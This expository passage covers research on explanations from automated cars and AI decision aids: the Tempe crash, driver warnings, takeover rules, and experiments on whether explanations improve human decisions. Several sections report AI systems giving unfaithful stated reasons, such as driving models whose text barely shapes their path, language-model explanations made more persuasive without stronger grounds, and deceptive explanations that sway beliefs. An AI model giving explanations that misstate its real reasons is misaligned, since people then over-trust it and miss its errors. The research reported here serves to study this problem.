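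Better automatic braking might have helped even a distracted operator. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber's later software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The companies produced both results themselves, and Volvo's simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

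### How far a car travels during a message

A car at 45 mph covers 20 metres per second, so a driver who spends two seconds reading a message travels about 40 metres before she starts to respond. Suppose that she then takes one second to react, and brakes as hard as the Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could (0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared). The distance she needs is

40 m (reading) + 20 m (reacting) + 22 m (braking) = 82 m.

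A car travelling at 45 mph covers 82 metres in just over four seconds, so the message must appear more than four seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. Uber's system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so a two-second message would still have been on the screen when the car hit Herzberg.

A driver needs much less distance to respond to a plain alarm. In Volvo's simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres away. A driver who responded within one second would have needed 42 metres to stop. If she had spent two seconds reading an explanation first, she would not have stopped in time.

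Spoken messages let a driver keep her eyes on the road, though she still has to listen to them. She also has much more time when the car can predict that it will need help, such as when its motorway exit is coming up.

### Messages about what, why and when

A message can describe what the car is doing ("braking"), give the reason ("obstacle ahead"), or instruct the driver to take over. The instruction is the most urgent in an emergency, although it explains nothing. How much a driver needs descriptions and reasons depends on what she has to do. At Level 2 of the standard scale of automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road the whole time. At Level 3, she may look away but must take over when the system requests it.

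*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports an early experiment on the wording of such messages. In a driving simulator at Stanford, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a car that braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", a second heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

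Koo and colleagues measured driving as well as attitudes. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Yet drivers liked the combined message least, found it the most stressful, and preferred hearing only the reason. A carmaker would therefore have chosen a different message based on customer satisfaction than based on driving performance.

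The evidence that the combined message made people safer is weak. The experiment recorded six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count differed significantly. With six measures, one may well differ by chance. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully, but they did not test this directly. The automatic braking responded to real hazards, so the experiment can't show whether giving a reason helps drivers notice when the car is wrong.

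DBusiness describes University of Michigan research in which explanations increased trust only if they came before the car acted. This finding does not show whether explanations affect how people drive.

### When the explanation is wrong

A car's explanation can be wrong even when its driving is good. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short videos of a simulated automated car. Each person saw nine situations, each in three versions with identical driving. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate message was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". Another version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason, and a third also gave the wrong action, merging right.

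| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Nobody drove in this experiment, so the last row shows only what people said they would prefer. The participants were mostly young, with an average age under 24. They saw both good and bad explanations of the same scene, which probably made the errors stand out.

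Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the car's driving fell although the driving never changed. Whether that reaction is a mistake depends on whether the explanation is faithful. If the car has classified a pedestrian as a cyclist, the wrong word reveals a fault that could matter at the next crossing, as it did in Tempe. Losing confidence is then sensible, even if the car braked correctly this time. If separate software wrote the sentence and got it wrong, the error reveals little about the driving, and a driver who takes over because of it may be relying too little on a good system. The participants could not tell which kind of error they were seeing.

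### Explanations before the drive

A driver has more time to absorb an explanation when she isn't responsible for the car. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance*, tested an AI racing coach on 41 ordinary drivers in a full-motion simulator. The participants drove a racetrack, watched the AI drive it for four laps, and then drove it again. During two of the AI's laps, one group heard where to steer, a second also heard why, and a third heard the reasons while a line projected on the track showed the best path. A control group only watched.

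This experiment measured driving mainly by how far people strayed from the best path. People who only heard where to steer improved by about 0.3 metres more than the control group, as did people who saw the path and heard the reasons for it. Those who heard both the directions and the reasons did not improve significantly more than the control group, and in interviews they complained of too much information. The reasons seem to have been useful only when people didn't have to translate spoken directions into positions on the track. These differences are uncertain because each group had only about ten people.

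Participants as a whole came to trust the coach more and grew more confident in their own racing skills, and the explanations made no significant difference to either. The control group, which heard no instruction, became worse at following the best path. Participants had some reason to feel more confident, because lap times fell by about 14 seconds on average across all the groups, but their confidence did not predict who had improved at the skill the coach was trying to teach.

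### Takeovers and silent failures

More recent studies look at whether explanations help drivers take control. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) had 64 people use a basic or an explanatory display in a simulated Level 3 car, and measured takeover time, steering stability and trust. The explanatory display did not significantly shorten planned or unplanned takeovers. Speed is not the only thing that matters in a takeover, because a driver who takes the wheel a little later may understand the traffic better.

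*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) found that drivers switched off the automation less often when they were shown what the car had perceived, and were no slower to respond when they had to take over. The display reduced underreliance if the drivers had been switching off a system that was working well, but it may have increased overreliance if some of those interventions were justified. Counting how often drivers switch off the automation cannot distinguish these effects, just as measuring how often a judge agrees with a risk score cannot show whether the judge used it well.

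The benefit may also depend on the kind of failure. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues tested explanations of adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately manipulates what the car's sensors detect. Preliminary results from their Level 3 simulator suggest that the explanations helped more with some attacks than with others.

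*Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* used recorded video to test a display that appears to float on the road ahead. Viewers had seven seconds before a takeover and saw the parts of the message either all at once or in stages. The experiment recorded where they looked and collected their ratings. They looked at the staged message less often, but less of it was visible for part of the seven seconds. Because nobody had to control a car, the study can't show which version would be safer.

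A system can request a takeover only if it detects that it needs help. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies silent failures, in which a Level 2 car misperceives the road but keeps driving and never asks the driver to take over. The Tempe crash was a silent failure until a fifth of a second before impact. The study's 48 participants drove a simulator with displays meant to help them anticipate such failures. A display for this problem has to be useful continuously, since no warning will prompt the driver to look at it, and it must not draw her eyes from the road.

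### Cars that write down their reasons

Some newer driving models write a reason for each manoeuvre. Engineers call them vision-language-action models because they take in camera images and output both text and a path for the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced one such model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained on driving examples labelled with the causes of each decision.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the driving model Alpamayo works. One part of the model receives the camera images, the car's recent movement and a text prompt, then writes a short text linking a driving decision to its causes, such as "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps". Another part starts with random numbers and refines them into a path, and it can draw on everything the first part processed, including the images, the car's movement and the written reason. The model could therefore produce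 the path from the images without using the written reason, even though the reason looks like the cause because it comes first.

To find out how much the text matters, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited it and left the images alone. In one edit, they had a language model rewrite the decision, so that "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" became a decision to nudge right because the truck was blocking the left side. They measured how far each edit moved the path, and subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning:

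effect of meaning = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase.

For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shifts in metres, and the last column shows how often the unedited path ended on the side named in the text.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 | 187 of 202 |
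| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning of its text, but rewriting its decision still moved the path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did.

AutoVLA's car went the stated way 93% of the time, the highest rate in the last column, but rewriting the stated decision hardly changed its path. The text and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images, so their agreement doesn't show that one caused the other. A passenger who checked the text against the car's movements would wrongly conclude that the stated decision determined the path.

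Alpamayo's results in that column look no better than chance, but the test may be too harsh because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the path ended. A car that moves slightly left within its lane while the road bends right may end up on the right without contradicting its text. The editing test doesn't have this problem.

Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the images, such as a vehicle given as the reason in the model's text. The new text no longer mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the text.

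A weak link between the text and the planned path is not necessarily dangerous. If the text wrongly reads "the path ahead is clear" when the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should plan its path from the camera images. But then the text would not explain why the car stopped.

A model can drive better without giving better reasons for its driving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its path. They compared Alpamayo before and after training that rewarded good driving, and had a person judge the reasons it gave in 200 scenes. The paths often improved even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

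They then trained a driving model with a second program that checks its text for consistency. The description must match the scene, the justification must follow from the description, the chosen manoeuvre must follow from the justification, and the path must fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. This raised their faithfulness score by 18% over training that rewarded only accurate paths, and by 4% over an existing method that also rewarded agreement between text and action. The model also responded better to rare situations, such as an obstacle the researchers had added to an image. These checks can expose an unfaithful explanation, but they can't prove that an explanation is faithful because, as Foutter and colleagues point out, a model can pass every check and still compute its path in a way its text doesn't describe.

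The models also have trouble recognising what matters in a scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked car on the shoulder. The car can proceed because the light is green, but should stop if the pedestrian steps out. The parked car is irrelevant. On 7,285 questions about such distinctions, the best of 13 models got 70.6% right, compared with about 46% for guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly were not significantly better at predicting how the car's path should change when the scene changed.

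A driver in an emergency would have little time to read even a perfectly faithful explanation. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving even for the model that produces it. Engineers and crash investigators have time to read the text and compare it with the sensor records, and these experiments are a good reason to make that comparison.

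### What the rules require drivers to be told

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it, including those of the EU. The car must show whether the system is active, monitor whether the driver is paying attention, and give increasingly urgent warnings if she is not. Manufacturers must explain the system's limits and may not present it as more capable than it is. These duties mainly concern what the system is doing and when the driver must act, and do not give her a general right to know why the system makes each manoeuvre.

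The earlier UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When the driver needs to take over, the system must signal this and keep driving in the meantime. If she doesn't respond, it must stop the car safely, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Ten seconds, or about 200 metres at 45 mph, is enough time to read a short message and look at the traffic. The rule gives drivers the time that the operator in Tempe lacked, but only for problems that the system detects.

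In January 2026 a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving. Its main safeguard is the manufacturer's documented case that the vehicle is safe, backed by monitoring once it is on the road. This approach makes sense for cars with no supervising driver, since nobody on board could act on an explanation.

The United States does not apply these UN regulations. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised the lack of federal safety standards for automated driving systems and recommended requiring companies that test them on public roads to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary. It asked for evidence that companies had planned for inattentive operators, but did not recommend that cars give operators more explanations.

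### Who holds the records after a crash

People hurt by an automated car can usually learn why it happened only if someone keeps the data and hands it over. Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive records of the Tempe crash. The victims of a Tesla crash in Florida had a much harder time getting data.

In April 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on drove through a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

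The car had sent crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes, but for years the plaintiffs could not get it from the company. An expert they hired recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla then acknowledged having received it but denied deliberately hiding it. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the system had detected the parked SUV and a person near it but had not warned the driver. Without the data, the jury would have had much less evidence beyond the driver's admission that he had looked away.

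The verdict did not depend on the data alone. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much, and the jury did not publish its reasoning. But the case shows why access to records can matter more to an affected person than the manufacturer's explanation. The company that holds the data may be the defendant, which makes its account part of the dispute.

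Regulation No. 157 requires a recorder that logs when the system was switched on or off, when the driver overrode it, and when it signalled the driver to take over, along with a broad reason for the request, such as a planned event or a system failure. This log can establish whether the person or the system was driving. In the Tempe crash, it would have shown that the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, but not that the system had discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

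## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

Researchers have tested AI explanations in hiring and driving, and also with people who price apartments, sort product reviews, solve logic puzzles or check facts. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments into one estimate, now cover dozens of these studies.

To find out what an explanation contributes, researchers have to give one group an AI's advice with an explanation and another group the advice alone. A company can easily make an explained AI look good by comparing people who use it with people who get no help. Those with help usually do better, but perhaps only because the advice is good.

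### What an explanation adds to the advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) makes both comparisons in a meta-analysis of 33 experiments that measured how often people chose the right answer. It reports each effect in standard deviations, meaning the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

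| Comparison | Participants | Effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If the typical spread in scores is 10 percentage points, explained advice raises the average score by about 5 points over no advice, while adding an explanation to advice people already have raises it by slightly less than 1 point.

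Even that may overstate the effect. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias based on flaws that could distort the result, such as unclear random assignment or dropping eligible participants after assigning them to groups. Explanations had an effect of 0.28 in the experiments with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The 0.05 effect could be due to chance. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its margin of error includes zero.

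In the comparison with no advice, by contrast, the low-risk experiments found a larger benefit (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37). The evidence that AI advice helps people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that explaining the advice helps them further.

Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases did about equally well, with no significant difference between them. But Haag's figures cover only accuracy, so they can't show whether people ignored the explanations or followed advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

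### Learning from feedback

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 74 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied the stricter test of human-AI synergy, which requires a person and an AI together to do better than either alone. On average, the pairs did worse than their better member alone. They tended to achieve synergy when the person was better than the AI and to fall short when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence led to synergy.

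In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reply that most of these studies gave people no chance to learn. The typical participant attended one session, judged about 30 cases without practice, and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 studies included groups that got such feedback.

Berger and colleagues re-analysed the same data and found that people with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. People with both explanations and feedback did better than that partner, by 0.30. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

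There is good reason to expect this pattern, because someone who learns the right answer after each case can discover what the AI's explanations tend to look like when it is wrong. The users in Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example did this with the highlighted punctuation.

The evidence for it is still thin. The positive estimate is based on 24 results, and its margin of error runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no synergy. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, and those that offered it may have differed from the others in other ways. The analysis also compares each pair with the better partner alone, not with a pair that got unexplained advice, so it can't establish that the explanations produced the gain.

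Even if feedback works, it would be hard to provide in court or in hiring, because judges and managers rarely find out whether they were wrong to jail or reject someone. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late, unreliable or missing feedback makes learning harder.

### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

Earlier experiments had mostly used AI that was far more accurate than the participants, which left people few errors to catch. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Some participants decided whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, and others did the same with book reviews. The AI classified about 84% of the reviews correctly. A third group answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. Each version of each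 task had about 100 participants, who learned after every answer whether they were right. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which nobody could do by copying the AI.

Everyone who got advice saw how confident the AI was, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote short arguments with the help of a preparation book.

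The human-AI pairs did better than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. People who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, and explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks.

Bansal and colleagues then separated the cases by whether the AI was right. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when that answer was right and worse when it was wrong. The explanation always supported the AI's answer, so it made wrong answers more convincing too. In comments that the researchers analysed, 42% of participants said they had used the explanations, but only 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. 9% said they had used the highlighted words to get through the reviews faster.

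The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw explanations did 5% better than people who didn't. Most of the AI's mistakes on that task were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who noticed a few learned to rely on the AI less.

One remedy is to also give the case against the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues highlighted words supporting each of the two most likely answers, but only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to work out which of the low-confidence answers were wrong, and they got no extra help with errors where the AI's confidence was high. Having a person choose the highlighted passages did not raise accuracy either, although more participants rated those explanations useful.

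### Trust and responsibility

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for psychological reasons why AI advice that comes with an explanation can mislead people. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half also saw a SHAP chart of what had influenced the AI. The researchers counted harmful switches, from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

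The explanations had opposing effects on harmful switches. People who saw them found the AI more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer harmful switches. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on helpful switches.

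Responsibility could matter a great deal in an office or a courtroom. Someone who expects to defend a decision usually examines it more carefully, and an AI that appears to have reasons may seem able to share the blame. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not trust or responsibility. They asked about both after the last car, so people who had often followed the AI may have reported more trust in it to make sense of what they had done.

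### A readable formula and an odd apartment

Too much information can also distract people from the case they are judging. Advocates of interpretable models expect people who can see a model's formula to notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this expectation in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), through four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York City apartment prices with a model's help.

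The model predicted an apartment's price as a weighted sum of facts about it. Some participants saw the weights and others did not. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. All participants saw the same eight facts and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model could account for differences between the groups.

In the first experiment, participants estimated what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-fact formula predicted the model's output best, so they understood it better. But they were no more inclined to follow the model on ordinary apartments, which would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were.

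The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the formula corrected these errors less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the US median, gave a similar result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had drawn attention away from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. The note essentially eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Participants without the note had the same facts on the screen but apparently overlooked the odd layout.

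These findings weaken the argument that courts should use readable models because judges will catch the errors. They don't affect the argument that a defendant can contest a score she can recompute, since she has only one case to examine and a strong reason to look for mistakes. A simple alert may help the judge more than a readable model would. Software could flag a risk score based on an unusual combination of facts without explaining the formula.

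### Making people think first

In the third apartment experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model. Those who then saw its formula corrected the model's large errors better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. Estimating first may have made them look at the apartment properly, although the researchers had not designed the experiment to test this.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea more directly in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation, because that takes effort, and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. Doctors face a similar problem with snap diagnoses, which hospitals interrupt with checklists and compulsory pauses, measures that researchers call cognitive forcing.

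Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by showing how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. Three versions forced people to slow down:

- In the first, people chose an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then could change it.
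- In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

Together, these versions significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explained suggestion immediately. People still followed some wrong suggestions on meals they would have judged better alone. The versions that reduced overreliance most were also the least liked. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others.

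Every version with an AI included explanations, so the experiment can't show whether forcing would work as well without them. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, the AI's reasoning led people to give their private knowledge less weight even though they always made their own decision first.

### The cost of checking

An alternative to forcing people to think before they accept advice is to make the thinking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain.

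A simple version of this reasoning is that a person checks when

chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the error > effort of checking.

Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and a person using it earns 50 cents for a correct answer. Checking the AI's answer is worth 10 cents on average. If working through the problem feels like 15 cents' worth of effort, she accepts the answer unchecked. An explanation that reduces the effort to 5 cents' worth makes checking worthwhile. An explanation that takes as much effort to follow as the problem itself gives her no more reason to check, and if the problem is easy, she can check the answer without an explanation.

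The experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues fit this account. When the researchers made the task harder, people who saw explanations used them and relied on the AI's wrong answers less than people who saw only its answers. Overreliance rose again when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when the researchers paid a bonus for correct work. In a separate test, participants gave up some of their pay for an AI with clearer explanations, or for an AI's help on a harder task.

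This helps explain why so many experiments found no benefit. A list of influential words doesn't make it much easier to decide whether a beer review is positive, since people can read the review themselves. It also supports Fok and Weld's argument about verification, with the added condition that a person must have a reason to check. A hiring manager who has 200 applications to read and won't find out about her mistakes has little reason to check.

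### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn a prediction into a fluent paragraph, which most people find easier to read than a chart of SHAP values. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such paragraphs improve decisions. Their 320 participants each judged 20 cases, predicting whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which later models have far surpassed. Its predictions were right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt. One group saw only the predictions. The other three also saw explanations, in a different style for each group: neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

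The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with none, and the persuasive one had a similar but less certain effect. The extremely persuasive explanation did not increase this any further, perhaps because people found it off-putting. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, so people with explanations seemed worse at telling good predictions from bad ones. That last comparison was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it in advance.

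Participants rated their confidence after each decision and then learned whether they had been right. The explanations did not change how closely participants' confidence matched their accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that feedback makes explanations useful, though 20 cases may be too few to learn from.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found an effect on confidence. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, either a paragraph from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from another model. They could revise their answer and confidence at each step.

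| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, though no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence slightly without improving their accuracy. No group went through the same steps without an explanation, so some of the increase in confidence may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time. Still, this is the pattern that critics of explanations fear. A second experiment with 100 people and similar puzzles also found no significant gain in accuracy from paragraphs, heatmaps or probabilities.

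The same researchers got a very different result on LSAT questions. They recruited 80 people and chose ten questions so that the AI was right on six. The explanations this time came from ChatGPT-5, except in one group, which saw the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
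| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People given the language model's explanations followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which is the goal of explainable AI. They were the only group to exceed the AI's accuracy of 60%. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it is too large to dismiss.

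The tasks probably differ in how easily a reader can check an explanation. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an argument with the text and see where it fails. A written explanation of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the shapes. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, participants could not determine from reading alone whether a student had passed. Predictions about defendants and job applicants can't be verified that way either.

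### Evidence that people can open

Other 2026 experiments gave people something to check the explanation against. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each verdict, participants chose whether to use it or do more research, and they could open the two documents the AI had relied on. One group got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got only the verdict and a certainty score.

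The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict, how confident they were in their decisions, or how much they trusted the AI. Across all three groups, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the documents. Almost everyone opened some of them, and 64% opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that provided only links to sources, 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Having the text one click away on the same screen evidently makes checking easy enough that most people do it.

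Participants who received explanations were less likely to read everything. About 83% of those without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Reading less did not significantly increase overreliance in this experiment, but participants could always ask for more research without penalty, which a judge or a manager with a deadline often can't do.

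In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people who knew the subject well and wanted to win. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. On the questions that teams discussed, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer.

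When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned their wrong answers 12% more often. Players could check a cited clue at once because they had just heard it. One team gave up its own answer for that of a less confident AI because a player trusted the AI's citation more, and the new answer was right.

However, the researchers did not vary the explanations at random, and an AI that can answer correctly may also be better at citing the right clues. Players also tended to trust explanations with superficial features, such as quotation marks and words repeated from the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. Citing evidence was the only feature that ranked highly as a predictor of both players' trust and the AI's correctness. The players' discussions suggested that explanations decided only 4.4% of their revisions, while agreement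 between the AIs decided 54.8%.

Gor and colleagues' results also give some support to Berger and colleagues. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end, after seeing over several rounds which AIs they could trust.

### Why a model's stated reasons may be unfaithful

According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model and hide the ways it fails. A language model can easily produce such explanations because it generates its reasons like any other text, by choosing words that fit what came before.

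Marusich and colleagues told GPT-4o to give its prediction first and then explain it. Because the model writes its text in order, the explanation could not have contributed to the prediction. The researchers then changed only the final instruction, asking for a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations became much more forceful, but the prediction stayed the same across all three styles in 56 of 58 income cases and 55 of 58 student cases. The more forceful wording therefore did not reflect stronger grounds for the prediction.

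Even when a model writes its reasons before its answer, the answer may depend little on them. When Manalu and colleagues rewrote a driving model's stated decision, its planned path changed far less than when they blanked its cameras.

People are poor at telling reliable explanations from misleading ones. Marusich and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of explanations written by language models. In one, by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read the explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. In the other, an experiment by Danry and colleagues, deliberately deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones.

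None of the experiments on language-model explanations described here measured both the explanations' faithfulness and people's decisions. Warren and colleagues came closest by building their explanations of the model's certainty around the passages that had affected it, which should tie the text more closely to the model's computation. People's reliance on the verdicts did not change significantly, and some found these explanations confusing.

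An explanation's faithfulness to how the model reached its answer matters less when a person can check the argument itself. If an explanation proves that an LSAT answer is right, it makes no difference whether ChatGPT-5 reached the answer that way. But a reader can't check a prediction that a student will fail, so an explanation that cites his absences helps her only if the model based the prediction on them.

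### When the AI is far more accurate than the person

The experiments above mostly used AI that was wrong between 16% and 50% of the time, which makes catching its errors valuable. As AI becomes more accurate, a person who overrules it is more likely to be rejecting a correct answer.

The best group in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment followed 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. The AI was right 60% of the time, and the group scored 72.5%, 12.5 points more than the AI alone. If they had shown the same judgment with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would have scored about 87% (0.95 × 89.2% + 0.05 × 47.5%), 8 points less than if they had copied every answer. At these rates, people outperform the AI only when it is right less than about 81% of the time. People might overrule a better AI less often, but its remaining errors might be harder to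 spot.

In some experiments, people assisted by a more accurate AI have done worse than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues list one in which people tried to identify fake reviews. They were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its advice. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by following all of its advice.

When Matschak and colleagues designed their experiment on car prices, their model was correct on about 98% of 1,000 test cars. A person could have matched that accuracy by copying the model without looking at the SHAP values. Its few errors were also hard to detect, so the researchers had to alter the data to make the model fail more obviously before they could study how people handle wrong advice.

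A rule can also determine when to defer to an AI, without anyone needing to understand why the AI chose its answer. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on their visual puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI clearly favoured one option, and had kept the person's answer otherwise. They calculated this afterwards from the same participants' answers, so a new experiment might find a smaller gain.

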